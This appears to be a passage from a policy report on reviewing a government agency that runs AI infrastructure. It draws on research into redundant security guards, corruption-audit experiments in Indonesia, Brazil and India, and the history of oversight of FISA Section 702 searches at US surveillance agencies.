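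Several reviewing agencies can cover more time than one only if they visit on different days. For example, six agencies might each inspect one day in every 60, each with an independent 0.30 chance of noticing abuse that is under way that day. If they all come on the same day, they catch a randomly timed 10-day abuse with probability 1/6 × (1 − 0.7⁶), or about 0.15. If they come 10 days apart, exactly one of them visits during the abuse, and the probability is 0.30. The director would probably prefer the joint visit and could reasonably argue that six separate inspections disrupt more work.

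Complete logs make timing less important for detecting abuse, because an inspector who arrives on day 60 can read about what happened on day 12, but timing matters just as much for stopping it. If an operation starts at a random point in a 60-day inspection cycle, the next inspection is 30 days away on average, and a 10-day operation will end before it in five cases out of six. If the inspectors then take 45 days to write their report and the agency has 60 days to reply, more than four months will have passed, which may be soon enough to prosecute the director but not to rerun an election campaign fairly.

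### How extra reviewers can make things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed to put more guards around its nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could leave a facility less secure. All three of his reasons also apply to inspectors.

The first is shared failure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose redundant hydraulic lines ran through the same part of the fuselage, so one accident could cut them all. An additional component can also cause a failure itself. Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* repeats two of Sagan's examples, an extra aircraft engine that might explode and an extra bodyguard who might be an infiltrator.

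Another reason is shirking. People may take less care when they expect somebody else to check, a problem that engineers don't face with redundant hydraulic lines. Norman suspects this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, though he doesn't show that fewer would have done better. Shirking can cancel the benefit of adding reviewers. If the presence of two other agencies lowers each reviewer's chance of detecting an abuse from 0.3 to 0.11, all three together have a 0.30 chance of detecting it, the same as one reviewer working alone.

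Sagan's remaining reason is overconfidence, since people take bigger risks when they feel protected. A legislature might let an operating agency hold more data, or give its director wider powers, because four inspectorates review the agency. If all four miss the same kind of abuse, the public would be worse off than with one inspectorate and a more cautious legislature.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another but replied that there was no public data on how strongly. Sagan had illustrated shirking with a single guard who is 75% effective, and assumed that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn showed that the result depends heavily on that assumption, because the force never collapses if each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85. The table gives the chance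 that at least one guard succeeds.

| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Bunn thinks the subtractive version is implausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't expect a handful of guards to become useless. He adds that having more guards can make each one better, because guards who might run from a fight they expected to lose will probably stay if they expect to win. Similarly, an inspector who might not accuse a powerful director alone may speak up if two other agencies have found the same thing.

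He adds a practical worry to Sagan's list. Facilities that hire in a hurry may check backgrounds less carefully, shorten training and overwork existing staff. Interviews at some American nuclear plants after 2001 suggested that all this was happening. A country that suddenly wanted 300 people able to inspect advanced AI systems would face similar pressure, because few people have the skills and AI companies pay them well.

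*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for shared failure and shirking as causes of backfiring, but not for overconfidence by itself. A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, so this result doesn't settle the disagreement. At a Stanford event recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

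The political scientist Michael Ting built a formal model of a related problem in 2003, in which agencies care about policy and dislike effort. Giving several agencies the same job helps a legislature when none of them shares its aims. If one agency already shares them, adding a second can make matters worse, because each may leave the work to the other. This suggests adding a reviewer of an operating agency when there is reason to distrust the existing reviewer, and otherwise giving the existing one more staff.

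### What audits change

Field experiments on corruption give firmer evidence about inspection, though they concern theft by local officials rather than an attempt to take over a country. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. The national audit agency normally inspected about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen areas, villages learned before construction began that an audit was certain.

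Olken used his own engineers, not the auditors, to measure whether this worked. They dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyed local prices and wages. They then compared what the road should have cost with what the village claimed to have spent. To allow for normal losses, such as sand blowing off a truck, they built four short test roads and measured how much material disappeared without any theft.

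About 27.7% of the reported spending on the main road items was missing in villages that were not promised an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that were. This drop of 8.5 percentage points narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Including culverts and other small works makes the drop 9.1 points and statistically significant, while one way of analysing the roads alone gives 4.8 points. A reduction of about eight points seems a fair overall estimate, which is large for a country where people might have expected officials to bribe the auditors.

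Most of the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that had also been audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit. This is encouraging for a review cycle, because the prospect of inspection might discourage an abuse even when inspectors would arrive too late to stop it.

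Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors reported faults in 90% of villages, but most were procedural. Half the villages had kept their expenditure ledgers improperly, and 38% hadn't followed the rules for buying materials. Villages with better paperwork also had less money missing, so these findings were a useful sign, but they rarely proved that anyone had stolen anything. An inspector at an operating agency could easily end up with a similar report, which might list 40 access requests without a second signature but contain no evidence of who read the candidates' messages.

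Some officials may also have switched to a benefit that the auditors didn't examine. In villages facing an audit, relatives of project officials got more of the paid jobs. Olken treats this as only suggestive, because officials under scrutiny might hire relatives for their reliability. The director of an operating agency has many such substitutes. For example, if reviewers count searches of named politicians, the director can instead search for everyone who attended a rally.

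The same experiment tested something close to a fire alarm. Some villages handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some of these also gave people anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the amount of missing money hardly changed on average. The invitations did reduce missing wages. Workers knew whether they had been paid and had a reason to complain, while nobody in particular lost out when a road contained too little gravel. The comment forms reduced missing spending only when they were distributed by schools instead of village leaders, who could give them to supporters. Complaints helped most when victims could see their own loss, which targets of secret surveillance can't do, and when officials didn't control the complaints process.

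### Surprise and punishment

Under Brazil's audit programme, municipalities could not predict when they would be audited, and the findings could lead to prosecution. From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities for audit in public lotteries held alongside the national lottery. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. For each audit, 10 to 15 auditors spent one or two weeks examining accounts, building works and services that federal money had paid for over the previous three or four years. Their reports were published online and sent to prosecutors.

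*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities that the lottery had picked for the first time with others it had picked before. It found about 8% less corruption in those that had already been audited. Both groups were subject to the lottery, so this figure measures what experiencing an audit adds to the threat of one. The programme as a whole may have reduced corruption by more than that, or perhaps by less if mayors had ignored the threat until the auditors came.

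Avis and colleagues think mayors learned from audits how likely another one was. Municipalities with local media reduced corruption by 7.5% for each additional neighbour that the programme audited, which fits this explanation because their mayors could hear about audits nearby. A past audit also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely. In their model, fear of such legal action accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption, and elections account for much less. That share depends on the model, but consequences seem to have mattered in Indonesia too, where audits worked best on village heads who faced re-election within two years.

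The evidence that audits work better when they are a surprise is only suggestive. In Puerto Rico, where politicians could foresee the audits, reports published shortly before an election reduced corruption, but the improvement had faded by later rounds. Avis and colleagues contrast this with Brazil, where a lottery nobody could anticipate decided who was audited. The two places differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of surprise, and in Indonesia, audits of village road building worked well even though they were certain and announced. Surprise probably matters more for abuses that people can postpone until the auditors leave, such as a director's database search, than for a road project, which is hard to delay.

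Brazil also shows that exposing corruption may not lead to anyone's removal. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that senior officials in audited municipalities kept their jobs even when the audit produced strong evidence of corruption. A director with a president's support would presumably be harder to remove than a municipal official.

### Who picks and pays the reviewer

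In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams checked some of the auditors' measurements by repeating them, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

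Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just under the legal limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate figures.

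The new arrangement changed assignment, pay and checking together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It does show that adding more auditors of the old type would have been futile. They all depended on the plants they measured, so their shared incentives, rather than their technology, would have led even twelve reviews to conceal the same pollution.

This is a reason not to let the director of an operating agency choose the inspectors or pay them from the agency's budget. A court or legislature could draw them at random from a list of qualified people, and a second reviewing agency could repeat a random sample of their checks. Unlike private auditors, public inspectors don't need to win next year's contract, but they may want a promotion, a friendly relationship with the agency or a later job there. The government also funds both the inspectors and the agency, so paying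 inspectors from a separate fund wouldn't solve the problem if the president gave the improper order and could cut that fund.

### Access, deadlines and the power to stop

Even honest reviewers need access to what they are reviewing. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African projects to evaluate AI and the roles of ten national institutes in three joint testing exercises. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computers, model access or funding never achieved more than partial independence. The study covers a small number of cases, coded from documents, and the projects tested models rather than investigating the people who use them. But the problem is likely to be worse for a reviewing agency, because the operating agency may own most of the country's suitable computers.

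According to a standard that Adan and colleagues draw on, evaluators need more than access to the model. They also need enough computing power to explore, enough time, and freedom to choose their methods and present their results. A reviewer looking for political spying would need logs of who used the models and for what, in a copy the operating agency can't edit.

Even a perfect copy omits whatever the agency never logged, and Olken's road survey suggests a partial remedy. His engineers compared the village's claims with a physical quantity that the village couldn't alter. Reviewers could similarly compare the logged computing jobs with the computing centre's electricity use, measured by meters that the agency doesn't control. A large unlogged operation would use more electricity than the logged jobs could explain. But the comparison could miss an operation that read the messages of 50 candidates,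 because that might use only a thousandth of the centre's capacity, and the meters and logs agree only to within a few per cent.

Reviewers can also test themselves. American nuclear facilities stage mock attacks on their own guards, and Bunn proposes using the results to learn how the size of a guard force affects its performance. A court could have a few trusted people make fake improper requests and count how many the inspectors find. Nuclear guards know when a test is under way, but log inspectors wouldn't have to be told. The results would replace the invented 0.3 in the calculations with an estimate. The main limitation is that the test's planners can only plant abuses they have thought of, so a high score wouldn't rule out a shared blind spot.

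A finding must have a consequence by a set date, or the director can keep promising improvements until the next review. One solution is for access to expire. If reviewers find that three administrators can run models without a log entry, those accounts could close automatically after 14 days unless the reviewers confirm a repair. This would shift the burden of persuasion from the reviewers to the director. Very serious findings would require a power to suspend a particular use immediately, subject to a court's decision within a few days.

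The Indonesian villages already had a version of this power. The project released its money in three instalments, and a village meeting had to approve the accounts before each new one. On average, about a quarter of the money still went missing. The meetings typically drew 30 to 50 people, mostly from the village elite, and the village head normally controlled the invitations. A power to stop does little good if reviewers are friends of the people they would have to stop, so the rules for choosing reviewers matter here as well.

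### Delay and more people with secrets

Every approval takes time, and some delays would hurt the public. A hospital under cyberattack, for example, can't wait for three agencies to approve the operating agency's help. Reviewing logs afterward causes less delay than requiring permission beforehand, so it makes sense to require permission only for unusual uses, such as searching citizens' messages, and to review the logs of routine defensive work afterward. The director could then describe the spying as routine defensive work, so reviewers would have to check how the agency classifies its jobs.

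Layers of review can also accumulate until nobody examines the substance of a decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes how American law increasingly checks whether agencies followed the right procedure, because courts and legislators struggle to judge technical decisions. In its example, changing one number, the limit on fine particles in the air, took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Under this kind of review, an agency that searched the candidates' messages might fully document its reasons without anyone judging whether they justified the search.

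Norman also points out that dedicated employees get around security rules that stop them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open locked doors or writing down long passwords. If an administrator needs two outside signatures for an ordinary task, a helpful colleague may lend her an account that already has them. The log will then record the wrong person, so a rule meant to help reviewers will have made their evidence less reliable.

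Repeated review also raises the risk of false alarms. If each of twelve independent reviews has a 0.05 probability of wrongly accusing somebody, the chance of at least one false accusation is 0.46. Officials who have seen several accusations prove false may dismiss a true one, especially if the director tells them to.

Inspectors who can see everything are also worth bribing, threatening or hacking. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance in any year of leaking something serious, independently of the others. With 20 inspectors, the annual chance of at least one leak is about 2%. With 200, it is about 18%. The same formula made repeated review look attractive, but here it gives the chance of a disaster. Bunn notes that having more people allows a partial defence, which is to require two for any sensitive task, as the keepers of nuclear weapons do. Requiring two inspectors to open a file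 together would make a lone leak harder, although either could still leak what they remembered.

Rotation involves a similar trade-off. According to Ferrali and Kim, Brazil sends its auditors to a municipality for only two weeks, partly to give local officials less chance to win them over. Frequent rotation at an operating agency would make inspectors harder to capture, but it would also give more people knowledge of the agency's secrets, and few inspectors would stay long enough to understand the systems they inspect.

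## What did years of repeated review find at US surveillance agencies?

American surveillance agencies have worked under nearly every kind of review described so far. Since 2008, lawyers, auditors, judges and legislators have checked how these agencies use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), on overlapping cycles. Under this law, the agencies hold a large, secret store of private messages, which their staff can search for information about American citizens. This is probably the best-documented case of several public bodies repeatedly inspecting a powerful system that outsiders can't see, though the system isn't AI infrastructure.

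### How a search for an American works

Section 702 lets intelligence agencies require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. Ordinary FISA surveillance needs a court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that under Section 702 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, instead approves a set of procedures for up to a year, and the agencies choose the targets themselves. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net.

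When an American writes to one of these targets, the message goes into the same store. The National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center all receive the raw messages. According to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, the FBI gets them for only about 3% of targets, but that is still more than 10,000 people and organisations.

Suppose an FBI agent suspects that a foreign spy has been writing to an engineer in Ohio and wants to run a search using the engineer's email address. Since 2024, agents have had to first write down specific facts that make the search likely to find foreign intelligence and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer. Some politically sensitive searches need the deputy director's approval, and political appointees may not take part in approving them. No judge sees the request. The Justice Department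 must audit the search within 180 days, and the engineer will probably never learn of it.

The director's search of the candidates' messages would look much the same, and a six-week operation could be over months before such an audit.

### Who reviews the agencies, and how often

| Reviewer | How often | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department and Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Visits about every two months; a joint assessment every six months | Report violations to the court and Congress |
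| Surveillance court | Every year | Refuse approval or order changes |
| Inspectors general | Irregularly | Investigate and recommend |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Irregularly, with major reports in 2014 and 2023 | Report and recommend |
| Congress | Whenever the law is about to expire | Change the power or let it end |

On their visits, Justice Department and ODNI staff read samples of the agencies' targeting decisions and searches. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence use the results in their joint assessments, which the government publishes in redacted form, often long after the period they cover. These reviewers are separate from the agencies they inspect, but all of them ultimately answer to the president.

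The court is more independent and has the strongest routine power. In February 2025 it refused to approve a new certification covering drug trafficking, and the government had to submit another version, which the judges accepted in April (ODNI, 2026). But the court normally hears only from the government, though it can appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side.

The oversight board combines balanced membership with repeated review, because no more than three of its five members can belong to one party. In 2023 it split three to two over whether the surveillance court should have to approve searches for information about Americans, with Democrats in favour and Republicans against. The board lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its Democratic members.

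Inspectors general have reviewed surveillance agencies infrequently. The Justice Department's inspector general reported on the FBI's use of Section 702 in September 2012 and next in October 2025, after Congress ordered another review. Most of the FBI's problems with searches occurred in the 13 years between the two reports.

### What reviewers found, and how late

An early failure involved a separate programme, the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. From May 2006 the surveillance court allowed the collection on condition that analysts searched only for numbers they had a reasonable, articulable suspicion were linked to terrorism. The court renewed its permission about every 90 days. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been comparing each day's new records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the condition.

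Judge Reggie Walton concluded in March 2009 that this central condition "has never functioned effectively". For the next six months the NSA needed the court's approval for each search, except in emergencies. The NSA told him that nobody there had a complete technical understanding of the system. An agency running AI models could say the same just as believably, which is worrying because reviewers usually depend on the agency's staff to explain what the system does.

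The court had also misunderstood how the NSA collected messages under Section 702. In May 2011, while seeking renewal of its certifications, the NSA disclosed that it took some messages directly from the cables and switches that carry internet traffic, and often captured bundles of messages when only one of them concerned a target. It then reviewed a sample of about 50,000 captures by hand, from which Judge John Bates estimated that it was collecting up to 56,000 wholly domestic communications a year.

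That was about 0.2% of the roughly 26.5 million captures a year from this source, so an inspector reading a few hundred of them could easily have missed the problem. In October Bates ruled that the NSA's procedures violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. He added that the government had now disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major programme for the third time in under three years. The NSA tightened its procedures within two months and later deleted older material.

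More frequent renewal didn't lead to faster discovery of problems in these two cases. The court reconsidered the phone programme about four times as often as Section 702, but in both cases it took roughly two years and eight months to learn of the problem. Two cases can't establish a rule, but the reason seems fairly clear. At each renewal, the judges read a government description of the programme that was wrong.

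One of the repairs made in 2011 also failed. The new procedures banned analysts from searching the captured internet data for information about Americans. In October 2016 the government told the court that NSA analysts had broken this ban much more often than it had disclosed before. Internal NSA reviews had found violations months earlier, and the court attributed the delay in reporting them to an "institutional lack of candor."

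At the FBI, by contrast, reviewers noticed improper searches fairly early but struggled to stop them. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) traces the problem to about 2016, when Justice Department lawyers began to find many more searches that broke the rules. They attributed many of these to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the rules. One mistaken batch job, which runs a list of search terms at once, could produce thousands of violations. In March 2017, for example, the FBI went against its lawyers' advice and searched for more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings and systems.

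Reviewers found no significant compliance problems in the years before 2016. Agents may have behaved well, but the FBI also kept poor records of its searches for information about Americans, which would have made violations hard to detect.

In October 2018 the court held that the FBI's procedures, as applied, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI changed its systems and training in 2019, but reviewers still found serious violations in 2020 and 2021. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a commentary by Locke Step in favour of warrants, reports that a court opinion of April 2022 counted more than 278,000 improper searches. The FBI had searched for people arrested during the 2020 protests, suspects in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

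The analyst who searched for the donors thought the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the identifiers had a strong enough connection to justify a search. This is the closest known case to the director's spying operation, and it is encouraging that reviewers caught it. But the analyst left a record and doesn't seem to have been trying to hide anything.

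| Problem | Began | Reviewers or court learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-records alert list | May 2006 | January 2009 | September 2013 |
| Domestic messages in internet captures | By September 2008 | May 2011 | August 2013 |
| NSA searches that broke the 2011 ban | After the ban | Court told in October 2016 | May 2017 |
| Widespread improper FBI searches | About 2016, perhaps earlier | From about 2016; court ruling in October 2018 | October 2019 |

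The two disclosures in 2013 came only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's programmes that June. Without the leak, the public might have waited much longer. Judge Walton's ruling was released four years after he made it, and the phone programme continued during that time under better-enforced rules.

### Counting the FBI's searches

For years, nobody outside the government knew how often the FBI searched FISA data for information about Americans. *FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported* (2022), a law firm's newsletter, explains that the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required other agencies to report such searches but exempted the FBI. ODNI published the first count in 2022, after changes to the FBI's systems made one possible.

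At first the FBI counted every search, so ten searches for the same address counted as ten. A year later it switched to counting repeated searches only once. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports 2,964,643 searches for 2021 under the new method.

| Year | Every search counted | Repeats removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,324,057 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 |
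| 2023 | Not used | 57,094 |
| 2024 | Not used | 5,518 |
| 2025 | Not used | 7,413 |

The early years in this series run from December to November. The count fell by 94% or 96% from 2021 to 2022, depending on the counting method. Comparing the first published figure for 2021 with the new count for 2022 would mix the two methods and exaggerate the fall.

The 2021 figure is also unusual because about 1.9 million of that year's searches came from a single effort to identify possible victims of foreign hackers who were attacking critical infrastructure. Without those searches, the older count for 2021 is about 1.5 million, and the fall to 204,090 in 2022 is about 86%. That is probably a better measure of how much the FBI's ordinary behaviour changed.

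The number of searches rose by 1,895, or 34%, in 2025. ODNI calls this a slight increase, which is reasonable relative to the millions of searches a few years earlier but less apt relative to the 2024 total.

### How much of the fall did the reviews cause?

Reviews started the process that led to the reforms. Justice Department lawyers found the violations, the court ruled against the FBI's procedures, and further court orders and instructions from the department's leaders led to the changes of 2021 and 2022. But the first round of reforms achieved little by itself. After the FBI introduced written justifications and new training in 2019, the ordinary search count stayed above a million a year, and reviewers kept finding widespread violations.

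The large fall followed a change to the software. Before 2021 the FBI's main search tool included Section 702 material unless the user excluded it, so agents often searched it without meaning to. The FBI reversed this setting in June 2021 and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The new setting alone probably explains a good part of the fall. If so, the reviewers' most useful contribution may have been getting the FBI to change a default, which doesn't depend on every agent remembering the rules.

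In 2023 the FBI added penalties for agents who repeatedly broke the rules through negligence. In April 2024 the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act required approval before every search for an American, and the number of these searches fell by 90% that year.

Many of the new restrictions applied only to the FBI. FEDagent's *FBI Use of FISA Database for U.S. Surveillance Drops while CIA’s Rises* reports that the FBI's searches fell in 2024 while searches by the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center rose. This suggests that the new rules, rather than a general decline in the need for searches, reduced the FBI's use. The pattern is also consistent with some work moving to agencies with looser rules, although those agencies have different jobs and there is no direct evidence that this happened.

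Improper searches by the FBI appear to have fallen from about 4,800 in 2022 to about 80 in 2025, mostly because agents searched less and partly because they followed the rules more often. HSToday, which covers homeland security, reported that the FBI's internal auditors found 96% of searches compliant after the reforms of 2021 and 2022, up 14 points from their first audit. The government's fact sheet gives 98.9% for 2025. The estimates of improper searches come from applying these rates to the annual search counts. If 4% of searches had still been improper in 2025, that year's 7,413 searches would have included about 300 improper ones. These estimates are rough because the audits didn't cover exactly the same searches as the annual counts.

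Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general that agents might be failing to run searches they should run, and missing threats as a result. ODNI partly attributes the drop in searches to "individual caution". At an agency that runs AI infrastructure, similar caution might lead an administrator to postpone checking whether hackers had entered a hospital's network, to avoid dealing with the approval form.

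### Searches that nobody logged

Officials can make a good case that the review cycle found and corrected the FBI's errors. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that oversight had brought the earlier problems to light, that the FBI no longer appeared to be searching improperly for Americans on a wide scale, and that most remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. Marquis (2025), in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*, thought the reforms had worked well enough to help persuade Congress to renew the law unchanged. The inspector general was more cautious because its evidence covered only one year under the new law.

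By then two offices were checking every search that the FBI had identified as being for an American. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, boasted of a "continuous double audit". The inspector general thought the two offices might be duplicating work, and noted that the FBI's own audit office had more than a dozen vacancies and was about to lose its independent status. Neither audit would cover a search for an American that the FBI hadn't identified as such.

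A secret court opinion of 17 March 2026 reportedly found such searches. An analyst might search for a foreign target, receive thousands of messages, and then filter them to show only those involving one American. The agencies hadn't treated the filtering as a search. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which cites the *New York Times*, the court decided that it was a search for that American and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The court still approved another year of collection. The Justice Department was later reported to be appealing.

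Critics argue in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that these searches escaped both the audits and the annual count. If they are right, both offices missed the searches because they were checking the same incomplete list. The number of counted searches may also have fallen partly because agents used filters instead. Nobody outside the government can estimate how many did or tell when the practice began, because the opinion is still secret.

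The court somehow learned of the filters despite this blind spot. Whoever told it must have examined what the software could do, rather than only checking the listed searches. This is a reason for an agency that runs AI infrastructure to let some reviewers use the access system themselves and look for actions it doesn't log.

Self-reporting is a wider problem at the FBI. Congress's audit office examined a different power, which lets agents look into people without much evidence, and found that the FBI relied on staff to report their own violations (GAO, 2026). The FBI thought this probably undercounted violations, but it hadn't assessed whether other tools could find more. The Justice Department also reviewed each field office's national security work only about once every four years. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, similarly told Congress that, under Section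 702, untracked searches could make the true number much higher than the official one.

Critics also complain that years of review left the underlying power intact. In April 2024 the House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement in a 212–212 tie, and the law it passed without one widened the range of companies the government could compel to help. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defends searching without a warrant by arguing that messages the government has lawfully collected are like tax returns it already holds, which investigators can read without a warrant. The surveillance court has repeatedly agreed.

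Another federal court has disagreed. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* reports that an appeals court held in 2019 that searching for an American might need separate justification, and that a district judge in New York later ruled that such a search required a warrant unless an exception applied. The case is on its second appeal. An operating agency would face the same question about bank or travel records it lawfully held for another purpose. If a country accepted the comparison with tax returns, it would have little legal basis for requiring new permission to search those records.

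The phone-records programme strengthens the critics' case. Reviewers made the NSA follow its rules, but over seven years of renewals they focused on how analysts used the records and mostly did not question the collection itself. Public debate about whether the programme should exist began only after Snowden's leak. In January 2014 a majority of the oversight board concluded that the programme lacked a legal basis, and the board found no counterterrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

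The record of these reviews is fairly reassuring about careless staff, but much less so about leaders who deliberately abuse a power or have had it interpreted in their favour. The best evidence of improvement comes from searches that the FBI itself identified and submitted for audit.

### An expiry date that came and went

An expiry date gives Congress more power than any other reviewer, because the surveillance authority ends unless both chambers vote to renew it. The expiry date helped to produce 56 changes to Section 702 in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit*. That year Congress also renewed the law for only two years, to 20 April 2026, whereas earlier renewals had lasted about five.

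Congress did not agree on a longer renewal of Section 702 in 2026. It extended the law twice, to 30 April and then to 12 June. The House approved a longer renewal on 29 April, with monthly ODNI reviews of the FBI's searches for Americans and criminal penalties for knowing violations, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 on 5 June against taking it up, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* recounts. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218, and Section 702 expired the next day.

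LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* reports that Democrats refused to support an extension because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyalist with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Findings about improper searches weren't the main cause. The Democrats' concern was still relevant to abuse of power, since Pulte had used his previous post to pursue mortgage fraud investigations of Trump's perceived opponents. The program's expiry date gave legislators leverage over who would run it, which the routine reviews did not.

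But the surveillance continued, because the law's transition rules keep existing authorisations valid until they expire, and the court had approved a year of collection in March. Companies must still comply, and the court still supervises them. In November Jay Clayton, the new director of national intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, testified that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced the amount collected. Unless Congress acts, the authorisation runs out on 17 March 2027, after which the government would generally need a court order for each target.

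Without this nine-month cushion, legislators might never let the law expire, whatever the agencies had done, for fear of losing intelligence immediately. But the cushion also removed most of the pressure to agree on reforms. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found little urgency in Congress a month after the lapse.

The law was still expired on 4 December 2026. Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA's director had asked Congress to restore it, and supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing for renewal before the new Congress took office. Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms, and civil liberties groups objected that using the defence bill would deny legislators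 a separate vote on warrants. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026) covered the larger package that might carry the defence bill, whose text the Senate's leaders hadn't yet released.

Legislators held this debate while the public could not read the most relevant court opinion. The Justice Department had given Congress the March opinion in classified form, and the law required a public version or summary within 180 days, by 13 September. The government had met similar deadlines in 2025 with at most two days to spare. This time it missed the deadline, and the only result was a letter of complaint from two senators. A publication deadline for reviews of an operating agency would need some automatic consequence, such as blocking the next authorisation until the report appears.

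### How far the comparison holds

Section 702 resembles AI infrastructure most closely in the problem reviewers face. They have to judge lawful-looking searches in a secret system, usually from records its users create, and the people affected can't help them. Section 702's history also covers many years and several presidents, unlike the experiments on road building and pollution audits.

Surveillance agencies are a weaker comparison on the question of who controls the system. Under Section 702, private companies hold the messages and can challenge an order in court, while the government divides targeting, searching and auditing among several agencies. An agency that runs AI infrastructure might hold the data, run the models and keep the logs itself. Fewer outsiders would then be in a position to stop its director than to stop an FBI director who wanted to spy on a campaign. In addition,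 most of the FBI's known violations were mistakes, and people leave better evidence when they don't think they are doing anything wrong.

AI models also make it harder to define a search. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that campaigns for changes to the law, warns that the government wants to use AI on Section 702 data. A user could ask a model which local politicians seem most likely to oppose a new policy and receive five names without typing any of them. The rules for FBI searches start from a term that identifies an American, which this request wouldn't contain.

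## Can those who are restrained remove the restraint?

Even a rule that covered such a request would protect nobody if the president could dismiss whoever enforced it. Balancing and review both depend on the people who hold certain posts. A leader who finds these limits inconvenient can dismiss those people, leave their posts empty once they go, or ask the legislature to repeal the rule. There is a lot of evidence about dismissals and vacancies from the United States since January 2025, but it concerns inspectors and commissioners, none of whom oversaw an agency running AI infrastructure.

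### Seventeen inspectors and an email

Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct from inside federal departments. The president can legally remove them, but he must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 of them without giving the required notice or reasons. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the White House personnel office sent a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and the department heads then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings. An inspector at an agency that runs AI infrastructure who lost access this way would also lose the logs and any chance of finishing an investigation.

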